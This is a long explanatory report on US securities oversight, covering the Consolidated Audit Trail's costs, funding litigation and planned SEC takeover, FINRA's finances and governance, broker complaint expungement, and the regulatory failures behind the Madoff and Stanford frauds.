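Some trading firms want to drop part of the matching to save money. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own capital, has urged the SEC to end what it calls duplicative reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, wants the CAT to rely on the exchanges' data where possible. The SEC has asked whether reports from one side would be noticeably less accurate, and whether regulators use the two-sided records for anything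 they could not do without them. An exchange's record of an order it received is probably reliable on its own, but if brokers did not report what they sent, regulators would lose an easy way to notice orders that went missing on the way.

### From data to cases

Surveillance software searches the records for patterns, such as a burst of canceled orders on one side of the market just before a trade on the other. A match produces an alert, which an analyst reviews and may refer to investigators. The data alone rarely settle a layering case, because the trader can claim to have canceled the orders after a change of mind. Investigators look for repeated instances of the pattern and use FINRA's power to demand messages and testimony to find out what the trader intended.

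In December 2022, SEC staff credited the CAT with helping them identify an alleged $47 million scheme in which an employee of a large asset manager tipped off a day trader about the manager's coming orders. The day trader could trade first and profit when the manager's orders moved the price. A customer code is valuable in such cases because investigators find the suspicious pattern by comparing two customers' trades over a long period.

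It is much harder to say how many cases the CAT has produced that regulators would otherwise have missed. FINRA's referrals of market abuse to other authorities fell by almost a quarter between 2020 and 2024, as the CAT came into full use. Traders may have become more careful, or FINRA may have become better at discarding false alarms, so the fall does not show that the CAT has failed, but the totals do not help justify its cost either. More data would not have helped the NYSE in the early 2000s, when its staff had thousands of alerts about specialists and followed up few of them.

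### Costs and votes

In 2016, the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost between $37.5 million and $65 million to build. By the end of 2022, the SROs had spent $518 million on it. The SEC had expected it to cost at most about $55 million a year to run, but by 2023 the annual cost was nearly $200 million. The original 2025 budget was $248 million.

Trading volume explains much of the overrun in running costs. At the top of the SEC's estimate, the CAT would have cost nearly $4 per million records. In 2023, it cost less than $2 per million but took in 116 trillion records, about eight times as many as the SEC had forecast. Higher volume does not excuse the failure to reconsider which records were worth collecting.

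In December 2024, the SEC reduced the processing required for options market makers' quotes. In September 2025, it also allowed more time for linking orders, and Paul Atkins, who had become SEC chair that year, said the audit trail's costs had "ballooned beyond belief". By late 2025, the SROs had cut the 2025 budget to $188 million and set the 2026 budget at $156 million. In December 2025, they proposed further changes that they expected to save $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. The SEC approved amendments in early 2026, including a cap on spending.

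One of these savings may make old misconduct harder to prosecute. The SROs are now allowed to delete all CAT data more than three years old, and options market makers' quotes after six months. FINRA's 2025 settlement with Robinhood covered orders from as far back as 2016. In a similar case today, investigators might have to rely on the firm's own records for the early years and be unable to check them against the exchange's reports.

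Critics blame the costs partly on the CAT's governance. The SROs own the company that runs it, and they alone vote on its operating committee. Broker-dealers sit on an advisory committee whose recommendations the SROs can ignore. The SEC could not give the brokers votes, because in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Exchange Act does not let outsiders vote on the operating committee of a plan like the CAT.

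In September 2023, the SEC approved a formula that split the audit trail's cost for each transaction equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the SRO responsible for the market. But an SRO could ask the SEC for permission to pass its share on to its members. If only FINRA passed on its share, broker-dealers would pay 77 percent of the total. If every SRO did, broker-dealers would pay all of it, even though the SROs set the budget. Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented, including Hester Peirce, a critic of FINRA, who argued that the formula gave the SROs even less reason to economize.

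### The Eleventh Circuit's ruling and the new formula

Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, challenged the 2023 order in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta. On July 25, 2025, the court struck it down as arbitrary and capricious, meaning the SEC had not reasonably explained its decision. Judge Brasher wrote that the SEC had said since 2012 that SROs and broker-dealers would both pay for the CAT, but had not justified letting the SROs pass on their entire share. He also faulted the SEC for refusing to redo its 2016 economic analysis, even though it knew by then that the real costs were several times higher.

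The challengers had also argued that the CAT itself was unlawful, but the court did not decide that question. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which supported the challenge, nevertheless described the CAT as a program "which Congress never authorized" in its press release *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025). The SEC maintains that the Exchange Act's provisions on record-keeping and the national market system give it the power to require the CAT.

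After the ruling, the SROs kept the system running with reserves they had collected under the canceled order. Citadel Securities objected, but the SEC held that neither the ruling nor the CAT plan prohibited using those reserves.

On March 16, 2026, in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the SEC approved a revised formula. It keeps the division into thirds but forbids an SRO to create a new fee that passes its CAT bill directly to members. An SRO may instead seek to recover the money by raising its existing fees, if it can show the SEC that the increase is reasonable, so broker-dealers could still end up paying much of the SROs' share. The formula is temporary, and the SROs may not bill broker-dealers for the CAT after March 31, 2028.

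The same two challengers sued again eight days later. In *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit declined on July 14 to suspend the order while the case continues. FINRA has meanwhile filed a proposed amendment to its Rule 6897 with fees to cover CAT costs from May through December 2026.

### Customers' names

The original plan called for the CAT to hold the name, address, date of birth and Social Security number of everyone who traded. That would have made it easy to identify a suspicious trader, but it would also have put the personal details of tens of millions of people in one place. Chris Iacovella, who heads the American Securities Association, called it a "honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of both foreign hackers and government surveillance without a warrant. Better security would address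 the hacking risk but not the objection to surveillance, because most people in the database are not suspected of anything.

In 2020, the SEC let the SROs stop collecting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and individuals' account numbers. In February 2025, it did the same for Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026, it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the SROs delete the details they already held.

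The customer codes remain, so an analyst can still see that one customer placed the orders in the layering example. To learn the customer's name, the analyst must make a specific request to the brokers, usually through the electronic blue sheets, which slows an investigation a little.

Opponents are not satisfied. *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*, the American Securities Association's announcement of its March 2026 lawsuit, calls the code itself an "Orwellian customer ID". *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the association also cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof that personal data are at risk in the agency's hands. The leak did not involve a CAT breach, but it matters more now that the SEC plans to run the system itself.

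### The SEC's plan to take over

Atkins announced in August 2026 that the SEC would restructure the CAT, rescind Rule 613, and assess whether it had the resources to take over the system (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The SEC issued the formal proposal on November 20. Under the proposal, the SEC would own and operate the system, and SROs and broker-dealers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it designates. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's annual budget. The plan aims to save more than $100 million a year (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). That is nearly two-thirds of the CAT's 2026 budget, so the figure may include savings the SROs have already made.

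The industry broadly favors public funding. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, had asked for it in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. SIFMA also suggested that FINRA CAT could stay on as the operator. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and Citadel Securities supported public funding too, and even the American Securities Association welcomed the proposal.

If the CAT were publicly funded, investors rather than taxpayers would probably still pay for it. Under section 31 of the Exchange Act, the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which collect the money from their members, who charge their customers. But Congress would decide how much to spend, and the SEC would have to defend the cost of any data it wanted to collect. Surveillance would also depend on Congress passing an adequate budget each year.

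The SROs would still have to enforce the rules against their members, so they would need access to a database they no longer controlled. Nasdaq and Cboe want all SROs to have equal access. The SEC has asked whether for-profit exchanges should get free access or pay for a license. Comments on the proposal are due by January 25, 2027. The SROs remain responsible for the CAT until the SEC adopts a final rule.

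## Who pays for and governs FINRA, and the erasure of brokers' records

FINRA pays its examiners, analysts and enforcement lawyers mostly with fees from the firms they police, and those firms elect part of its board. This gives the firms several ways to influence how hard FINRA looks for misconduct, though it does not prove that FINRA is lenient with them.

### Where FINRA's money comes from

FINRA budgeted $1.62 billion in operating revenue for 2026 (*2026 Annual Budget Summary*, 2026). About two-thirds is regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of brokers. Another quarter comes from charges for services, such as registering brokers, running qualification exams, reviewing advertisements and arbitrating disputes. Exchanges and other regulators pay the rest for work FINRA does under contract.

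| Source ($ million) | 2025 actual | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees from member firms | 990.9 | 1,089.2 |
| Fees for services | 386.5 | 420.3 |
| Contract work | 285.6 | 113.9 |
| Fines | 77.6 | 0 |
| Investment returns | 222.2 | 0 |

The 2025 figures come from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). They include subsidiaries such as FINRA CAT, which the budget leaves out, so the two figures for contract work are not comparable. The budget assumes no investment gains or losses. It also assumes no fines, so that FINRA can cover its costs without imposing any.

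Member firms took in $776.8 billion in 2025, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth*. FINRA's regulatory and service fees came to about 0.2 percent of that, before rebates.

In 2024, FINRA expected its spending to outpace its revenue, and its board unanimously approved a plan to raise fees (FINRA 2024). Trading and firms' revenues then grew faster than FINRA had forecast. It returned $50 million of 2024 fees to members in 2025 and $100 million of 2025 fees in March 2026. During 2025 it also cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700, mainly through voluntary buyouts, and it budgeted about 10 percent less for operating expenses in 2026 than in 2025.

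FINRA also has $2.3 billion in reserves, built up from the sale of Nasdaq. Its board aims to keep at least a year's spending in reserve, and it now has enough for about a year and a half. FINRA could therefore expel a large member without running short of money.

### Fines and executive pay

A regulator that keeps its fines may be tempted to impose them to raise money. To prevent this, FINRA accounts for fines separately, and its board or the board's finance committee must approve every use. They can approve only four kinds of spending:

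- one-off projects that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply;
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's own staff;
- projects needed to meet new legal, regulatory or audit requirements;
- rebuilding the reserves if they fall too low.

In 2025, FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines and had $84.9 million of spending that qualified to be paid for with fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. (The higher total for fines in the annual report includes $3.4 million of disgorged profits, which go to FINRA's investor education foundation.) The qualifying spending included $10.4 million on examiners' software and $8.8 million on staff training. Reserves and surplus revenue covered the remaining $10.7 million, so another dollar of fines would have saved FINRA a dollar of its other money. Fines are therefore not fully separated from the rest of FINRA's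 finances, but the incentive to fine for revenue is small, because fines brought in only about a third as much as FINRA's investments did.

Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, has a salary of $1.1 million and received $2.51 million in incentive pay in March 2026. The next four executives each received between $1.15 million and $1.6 million in salary and incentives. A committee made up only of public governors recommends the chief executive's pay to the board and approves the pay of the executives who report to him. FINRA says fines play no part in these decisions.

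The committee compares FINRA's pay mainly with pay at financial firms, because FINRA recruits from them and loses staff to them. This is a reasonable way to fill specialized jobs, but it leads to much higher pay than a comparison with government would. The SEC's chair, who supervises FINRA, earns a small fraction of what Cook does.

### Who chooses the board

FINRA's board normally has 22 seats: the chief executive, eleven public governors and ten industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with the seats divided by firm size as they have been since the 2007 merger. The board appoints the public governors and the other three industry governors, who represent particular kinds of business. Governors serve three-year terms.

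A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer, but FINRA's by-laws cover only about the past year, so a former brokerage executive can qualify fairly soon after leaving the industry. Public governors are chosen by a board on which member firms are heavily represented, and the public has no vote. FINRA has now asked the SEC to let it give the industry a majority of board seats.

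### Conflicts over money, rules, careers and size

The board approves the budget, so people from member firms help decide how much FINRA spends on inspecting those firms. FINRA can return unspent money to the firms as a rebate. In 2025, it reduced its staff and approved rebates. It attributes the staff cuts to greater efficiency, and better software may well replace some examiners, but firms that wanted fewer inspections would have welcomed the same decisions.

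Members also influence the rules. They sit on FINRA's advisory committees and comment on its proposals, which gives FINRA practical knowledge it would struggle to get elsewhere. But some rules set the terms on which customers can bring claims against those members. Most customers with a claim against a broker must take it to arbitration, usually in a forum that FINRA runs. Some commenters want firms to be able to opt out of that forum for large claims, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026). From 2021 through 2025, 71 percent of the customer cases that closed there ended in a settlement. Customers won damages in 43 percent of the cases that arbitrators decided after a full hearing. That rate doesn't show whether the forum is fair, because nobody knows how many of the claims deserved to succeed.

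Staff careers create a different problem, because an examiner who hopes to work for a large broker may not want to offend it. But a firm may prefer to hire an examiner known for thoroughness. Senior people move in both directions. Richard Ketchum, who attacked the odd-eighths study when he was at the NASD, worked for Citigroup before he ran the NYSE's regulatory arm and then FINRA. The best evidence on such moves concerns the SEC. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, though there were signs of leniency in one subgroup. FINRA's examiners do different work, so this finding offers only weak reassurance about them.

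Large and small firms also want different things from FINRA. Roughly nine in ten members are small firms, meaning those with no more than 150 brokers, but large firms employ most of the brokers and elect as many governors as small firms do. A large firm can spread the cost of a compliance system over thousands of employees. It may tolerate an expensive rule, or even welcome it, if smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

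### Why an SRO that serves its members investigates too little

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modeled an SRO whose only aim is its members' welfare and whose task is to stop agents, such as brokers, from cheating customers. The SRO first chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish. The agents then compete for customers by offering contracts.

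In the model in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014), an agent invests a customer's money and sees the result, but the customer does not. If the investment does well, the agent can report that it did badly and keep the difference. The customer can deter this by relying on the SRO to catch and punish liars, or by promising a success fee large enough that the agent earns more by being honest. If the SRO rarely investigates, the threat of punishment is weak and the customer must offer a larger fee. Weak enforcement therefore raises the earnings of all agents, even if none of them cheats and they compete with one another in every other way.

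This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the published model. An investment gains $100 half the time and nothing the other half. A broker who hides a gain keeps the $100 if the SRO doesn't investigate and gets nothing if it does. If the SRO investigates half of all reports of no gain, hiding a gain earns the broker $50 on average, so the customer must offer a success fee of $50.

Each investigation costs $20, which customers pay. Honest brokers report no gain half the time and the SRO investigates half of those reports, so the average cost is $5 per customer. The customer's expected gain is $25 after the success fee, or $20 after paying for investigations. If there are 1,000 potential customers, whose other uses for their money are worth amounts spread evenly from $0 to $40, half will invest: those whose alternatives are worth less than $20. The table repeats the calculation for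 other investigation rates.

| Reports investigated | Success fee | Customer's expected gain | Customers who invest | Brokers' total expected fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $75 | $10 | 250 | $9,375 |
| 50% | $50 | $20 | 500 | $12,500 |
| 75% | $25 | $30 | 750 | $9,375 |
| 100% | $0 | $40 | 1,000 | $0 |

Customers would want every report investigated. Brokers do best when 50 percent of reports are investigated, because a lower rate drives away too many customers and a higher one cuts the fee too much. An SRO that served only brokers would therefore choose 50 percent, much as a monopolist chooses the most profitable price.

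Now suppose a government agency will raise the investigation rate to 75 percent whenever the SRO investigates less than that, but can't fund a higher rate. Its investigations cost $60 each because it has less information. If the SRO stays at 50 percent, the agency investigates another 25 percent, and the extra cost reduces the customer's expected gain to $25. Then 625 customers invest, and brokers earn about $7,800. If the SRO investigates 75 percent itself, the agency stays out and brokers earn $9,375. The SRO is better off doing the extra work, although its members would prefer to have no agency.

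DeMarzo and his coauthors reach the same conclusion in their general model, where the government weighs its own costs and benefits. The SRO investigates just enough to keep the government from stepping in. A credible threat can therefore improve enforcement even if the government never brings a case, so the threat's effect is hard to measure.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested this prediction in a laboratory, with participants playing the SRO and the government. In one version, each could choose an investigation rate of zero, 32 percent or 67 percent. The SRO player would earn 17 points by choosing 32 percent if the government player then did nothing. But the government player would earn more by adding investigations, which reduced the SRO player's payoff to 10. The SRO player could earn 11 by choosing 67 percent at the outset, which gave the government player no reason to act. The results supported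 the theory, but the experiment fixed how customers and agents would respond, so it tested only how the two enforcers responded to each other.

The theory assumes that the government sees what the SRO does before responding. If both choose at once, the SRO may leave all the work to the government, according to *Self-regulation and meta-regulation*. In the illustration, once the agency had committed to investigating 75 percent of reports, any further investigation by the SRO would only reduce brokers' earnings. The proposed remedy is fairly light supervision, in which the government checks that the SRO carries out its announced policy. For FINRA, that would mean the SEC inspecting its work as well as approving its rules.

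FINRA doesn't fit the model exactly. It would fit better if industry governors held a majority on its board, but public governors hold half the seats and outnumber them.

Customers can also protect themselves by avoiding brokers with bad reputations, which penalizes those brokers. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that SRO investigations can crowd out this penalty and leave customers worse off. FINRA also affects brokers' reputations more directly. It runs the public database of complaints against them, and for years its arbitrators routinely let brokers delete entries.

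### How brokers had complaints erased

FINRA and the state securities regulators keep brokers' histories in the Central Registration Depository. It includes customers' complaints and lawsuits as well as criminal and disciplinary records. Regulators use it to license brokers and plan examinations, and firms use it when hiring. The public can see much of it for free on the BrokerCheck website.

A complaint in the database may be false, so brokers can apply to have it removed, a process called expungement. An arbitrator must find that the complaint was false, clearly erroneous or factually impossible, or that the broker had no part in the alleged misconduct. A court must then confirm the decision. FINRA tells arbitrators that expungement is an extraordinary remedy.

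Some requests attract sympathy without obviously meeting this test. An award posted by California's financial regulator (DFPI, 2026) describes a broker with more than 22 years in the business who wanted to erase a single $5,000 complaint from early in his career. The customer had settled with the firm within two months and was still doing business with the broker more than fifteen years later. These facts make the complaint look minor, but they do not by themselves show that it was false.

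PIABA, the association of investors' lawyers, and its foundation have tracked expungement since 2013, and *2023 Updated Study on FINRA Expungements* (Doss, Borg and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the findings. In about 1,600 awards from cases that investors filed between 2007 and 2011, arbitrators granted around 90 percent of expungement requests. Firms often settled with customers on the condition that they would not oppose expungement, so the arbitrator heard only the broker's side. FINRA banned such conditions in July 2014 and gave arbitrators more training.

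Brokers then began waiting until the customer's case was over and filing a separate claim, known as a straight-in request, against their own firm. The firm was nominally the opponent, but it also benefited from a cleaner record and seldom objected. The broker and the firm could help choose an arbitrator likely to grant the request. Many brokers also asked for $1 in damages, which let one arbitrator hear the case instead of three, and dropped the demand at the final hearing. PIABA estimated that FINRA lost more than $6 million in revenue by allowing such cases.

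PIABA's foundation examined 1,078 expungement cases from January 2015 through July 2019. Customers opposed the request in only 141 of them. Arbitrators denied 36 percent of those requests, compared with 9 percent when no customer took part. Customers with stronger complaints were probably more likely to take part, so their presence may not explain the whole difference. Still, an arbitrator who hears only the broker's side has little chance of discovering that a complaint was true.

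From January 2019 through August 2023, arbitrators still granted expungement in 2,259 of 2,506 straight-in cases (about 90 percent), according to Mondovisione (2023), and firms did not oppose the request in 92 percent of cases.

In 2015, FINRA disputed the importance of PIABA's figures by pointing out that only 11 percent of all the cases in that year's study had led to a recommendation for expungement, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra efforts fail to reduce brokers' record-cleansing*. But that percentage includes cases in which nobody asked for expungement or no arbitrator ruled on it, so it is a poor measure of how carefully arbitrators examined the requests they received.

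### Whether erased complaints predicted misconduct

Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, used 6,660 erasure requests that brokers made between 2007 and 2016 to test whether arbitrators were removing only false complaints. If they were, brokers with erased records should have behaved no worse than others afterward. Brokers tried to erase about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms made against them. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. That rate is lower than PIABA's, partly because PIABA counted an award as a success if it erased any one of several complaints.

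Brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. The erased complaints therefore contained information customers could have used. However, this comparison does not show that erasing a complaint changed anyone's behavior, because brokers who attract complaints may be riskier to begin with.

To separate the two explanations, Honigsberg and Jacob used the randomness in how FINRA assigned arbitrators. An algorithm drew up a random list of candidates for each case, and the parties chose from it. By chance, some lists contained more lenient candidates than others, so the researchers could compare similar brokers with different odds of winning expungement. For brokers in borderline cases, winning expungement led to about 0.31 more years in which they faced an allegation, including allegations they later had erased.

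Much of this increase came from further successful expungements, so the finding partly reflects brokers using the process again. It is also based on allegations, some of which may have been false. But the effect has a plausible explanation, because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely and expungement removes the earlier complaint from the count. Expungement also helped brokers keep their jobs. By one estimate, borderline brokers who won were 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm than those who lost.

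Other research explains why past complaints are useful. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru collected the BrokerCheck records of everyone registered as a broker in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted a customer dispute as misconduct only if it ended in a settlement or an award, leaving out pending complaints and those the firm had denied. They also counted regulatory penalties, certain dismissals and criminal cases as misconduct. They compared advisers at the same firm in the same county and year, so that differences between firms or local markets would not distort the result.

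About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was around five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. Of those, 44 percent found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms where misconduct was already more common, which undid part of the punishment. The study could not include complaints that brokers had already erased.

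FINRA's own economists also found that brokers' records could help predict who would harm investors (Qureshi and Sokobin 2015). The fifth of brokers predicted to be riskiest accounted for more than 55 percent of the cases of harm, according to Honigsberg and Jacob. FINRA thus had good evidence that its database of these records could help it find dangerous brokers while its arbitrators were approving most requests to delete information from them.

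### The 2023 rules and their results

FINRA's first reform proposal, in 2020, would have sent straight-in requests to panels of three specially trained arbitrators. PIABA objected that panels of three had been granting requests about as often as single arbitrators, because both heard the same one-sided evidence. FINRA consulted the SEC's staff in 2021 and withdrew the proposal. In 2022 it proposed a stronger version, which the SEC approved. This is roughly what DeMarzo and his coauthors would predict, although investors' lawyers and state regulators had also been applying pressure.

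The new rules took effect on October 16, 2023. FINRA now chooses the three arbitrators at random from a special roster, and the parties cannot reject any of them. All three must agree to an expungement. The broker must file against the firm where the complaint arose. The deadline is two years after the customer's case ends or, if there was no case, three years after the complaint appears in the database. FINRA must notify the customer and the state regulators, who can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses.

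Brokers filed 143 straight-in requests between October 16, 2023, and December 1, 2024, down from 681 in the same period a year earlier, according to Rozen's *Expungement Requests at Finra Drop Nearly 80% Following Reforms*. The earlier figure was unusually high because brokers rushed to file before the deadline. Filings have since recovered somewhat, from 144 cases in 2024 to 313 in 2025 (a case can include several requests), according to FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*, which also gives the outcomes of straight-in requests under the new rules.

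| Decided | Granted | Denied | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38 | 24 | 61% |
| 2025 | 174 | 80 | 69% |
| January 1 to February 27, 2026 | 46 | 15 | 75% |

Arbitrators are denying a much larger share of requests than before. But the time limits and higher costs should have discouraged brokers with weak cases, and panels applying the same scrutiny to stronger requests would grant a larger share of them. The rising share of successful requests could therefore reflect stronger requests or less demanding panels. The 2026 figure covers only two months.

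Some brokers have also bypassed FINRA's forum by going directly to court or to private arbitration services, which do not publish their decisions and may not notify the customer or the state. These brokers must still obtain a court order and name FINRA as a defendant, which gives FINRA a chance to object. FINRA declined to tell Rozen how often brokers who bypassed its forum had named it in court.

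Edwards (2023), a law professor who had pressed FINRA for changes, thinks arbitration is the wrong process because most requests to remove complaints still receive no real scrutiny. He prefers an administrative procedure in which officials would decide the requests, without depending on a customer to return years later and argue about a case that had already ended.

### How well the SEC oversees FINRA

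The SEC can inspect FINRA and review its rules and penalties, but it does not publish its inspection reports. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the few reviews that Congress has ordered.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to hire a consultant to study its organization. The consultant, the Boston Consulting Group, recommended in its March 2011 report that the SEC strengthen its oversight of SROs, including FINRA. It also concluded that the SEC did not have enough money for everything Congress expected of it, so Congress would have to increase the SEC's budget or reduce its duties. Relying more on SROs was one way to reduce the SEC's duties, but it would have made supervision of SROs even more important.

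Dodd-Frank also required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. In 2012, the GAO found that the SEC regularly inspected FINRA's main regulatory programs, such as examinations, but had paid little or no attention to areas such as governance and executive pay. SEC officials said they had concentrated on the work that affected investors most. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but weak governance can undermine the regulatory programs too. The GAO also found that FINRA did not systematically check whether its rules had worked, and recommended that the SEC encourage it to do so. FINRA began such reviews in 2014.

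Later reports were more favorable. In 2018, the GAO found that the SEC had followed its internal guidance when inspecting FINRA's governance, though this did not show that the governance was sound. In 2021, the GAO concluded that the SEC could do more to achieve its goals for overseeing FINRA.

In 2016, the SEC moved examiners from broker-dealers to investment advisers, relied more on FINRA to examine broker-dealers, and set up a dedicated group to oversee FINRA. This fits the light supervision that the theory recommends, but it may have weakened the threat that the SEC will step in if FINRA does too little, because having fewer broker-dealer examiners makes the SEC less able to do so.

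### The opposite complaint, from small firms

Investors' lawyers accuse FINRA of serving the industry, while many small firms say it burdens them with rules and penalties meant for much larger businesses. Some small-firm executives think FINRA brings easy cases against them to keep its enforcement numbers up.

Critics who say FINRA targets small firms can point to its 103 formal disciplinary actions against them in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2024, even though its cases against broker-dealers fell overall. The figures come from a law firm's count reported by InvestmentNews. But FINRA has well over 2,500 small members, so most of them faced no action that year. Small firms may also break more rules because they have fewer compliance staff. To show that FINRA targets them, a study would have to compare how it treated large and small firms that had committed similar violations.

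The falling number of firms is also weak evidence. FINRA has lost more than a third of its members since the 2007 merger, and compliance costs may have contributed. But commissions have also fallen, firms have merged, and many brokers have moved into investment advice, which FINRA does not regulate.

FINRA replies that it is already reducing the burden. Robert Colby, its chief legal officer, wrote that it wants rules that protect investors "without imposing unnecessary burdens on firms" (FINRA, 2025). Its Sanction Guidelines set lower fines for small firms, it offers free compliance training, and its revenue has grown about half as fast as its members' revenue over the past 15 years. It responds to accusations of capture by saying that public governors sit on its board, the SEC inspects it, and Congress can question it.

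The two complaints are compatible, since FINRA could be too lenient with large firms and too strict with small ones.

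## The Madoff and Stanford frauds

On December 11, 2008, the FBI arrested Bernard Madoff, who had confessed to running a vast Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and presents the payments as profits. Two months later, the SEC sued the Texas financier Allen Stanford over another Ponzi scheme. FINRA and the SEC had each examined both men's American firms several times. Since 1997, SEC examiners had suspected that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme.

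FINRA and the SEC each investigated their own failures. For the *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009) reviewed FINRA's examination files and interviewed its staff. All four committee members were public governors on FINRA's board. At the SEC, the inquiries were conducted by the inspector general, H. David Kotz, whose office audits and investigates the agency from within.

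### Madoff's invented trades

Madoff founded his broker-dealer in 1960 and built it into a respected market maker. Within the same company he also managed clients' money, an investment advisory business that the SEC regulates and FINRA does not. He told these clients that he bought baskets of shares in large American companies and used options to limit losses. The advisory business never made a trade. Madoff put the clients' money in an account at JPMorgan Chase, paid withdrawals from it, and sent out fictitious statements. He kept the account off the broker-dealer's books and ran the scheme from a separate floor. Bowsher and colleagues put investors' losses at $64 billion, which includes profits that never existed.

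The committee found no sign that anyone had complained to the NASD or FINRA about the scheme. The SEC received six substantive complaints, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009).

| Date | Regulator | Warning or examination | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | SEC | An associate of Madoff offered "100%" safe investments, all placed through Madoff | The SEC made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but did not ask whether Madoff had taken it from other clients |
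| 2000–2001 | SEC | The financial analyst Harry Markopolos complained twice, and two publications questioned Madoff's steady returns | The SEC opened no examination |
| 2003–2004 | SEC, Washington | A hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff could be trading as many options as he claimed | Examiners looked mainly for trading ahead of customers, and never sent a letter they had drafted asking the NASD for trading data |
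| 2004–2005 | SEC, New York | Examiners found emails in which another firm's staff explained why Madoff must be misstating his options trading | They also looked mainly for trading ahead of customers, and accepted Madoff's answers |
| 2003, 2005 and 2007 | NASD | Three routine examinations | Madoff's firm told examiners it had no customers |
| 2005–2006 | SEC enforcement staff | Markopolos sent about 30 reasons to suspect a fraud | Staff concentrated on whether Madoff should register as an adviser, and took no formal action once he agreed to |
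| 2006–2008 | SEC | A "concerned citizen" wrote twice, the second time alleging that Madoff kept two sets of records | The SEC never examined Madoff's newly registered advisory business |

### The check that would have exposed Madoff

The Depository Trust Company (DTC) holds most American shares, even as they change owners, and records electronically how many are in each broker's or bank's account. Madoff's clients left their shares in his custody, so any he had really bought in the United States would have been in his firm's account at DTC. To check, an examiner only had to add up the shares on one client's statement and ask DTC how many the firm held.

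For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), consultants compared Madoff's paperwork with records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC). They chose 14 large companies and one client, the investment fund Fairfield Sentry. According to Madoff's paperwork, this fund alone owned 35,682,300 shares in those companies on January 26, 2005, almost 400 times the 90,200 that DTC's records listed for his whole firm that day. The firm probably held most of those 90,200 shares for its market making.

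Comparing trading records would have raised the same concern. According to the statements of two related funds, Madoff bought and sold 1,643,600 Oracle shares for them on March 14, 2005, but his firm had reported trading about 137,000 that day for all its business. The NASD had the firm's trade reports but had never seen a client's statement, while the SEC's examiners had statements but did not ask for the reports. Investors could not have made the comparison, because only regulators and market operators had access to the data.

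Madoff was ready to claim that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, so examiners would have had to make further inquiries abroad to prove that the shares did not exist. But the claim was weak, because few people traded American shares in London at that hour, and Madoff would have had to trade hundreds of thousands of shares in each company there every day.

The SEC also had chances to check with the other parties to Madoff's supposed trades. In May 2005, the New York examiners wrote to Barclays, which Madoff had said cleared his London trades. Barclays replied that his account there had no recent transactions, but that its British affiliate also did business with a Madoff company. The examiners never contacted the affiliate. The following year, the NASD told enforcement staff that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, but the staff did not follow up.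 The staff also drafted a letter to the European firms that had supposedly sold him options, but decided not to send it.

Madoff expected the SEC to check his trades with DTC. When the SEC questioned him in 2006, he gave it his firm's DTC account number. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to the ABA Journal. The SEC never called DTC. In 1992, its examiners had wanted to see DTC's records, but they got them from Madoff instead of directly from DTC.

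### Stanford's certificates of deposit

Stanford owned a bank in Antigua and a Houston firm, Stanford Group Company, which was both an NASD member and a registered investment adviser. The firm sold the bank's certificates of deposit (CDs). A CD is normally a low-risk deposit that a customer leaves with a bank for a fixed period at an agreed rate of interest. The bank promised unusually high returns from safe investments that it could sell quickly, but it put much of the money into risky ventures that were hard to sell. By February 2009, investors had about $7.2 billion in the CDs. A jury convicted Stanford in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to 110 years in prison.

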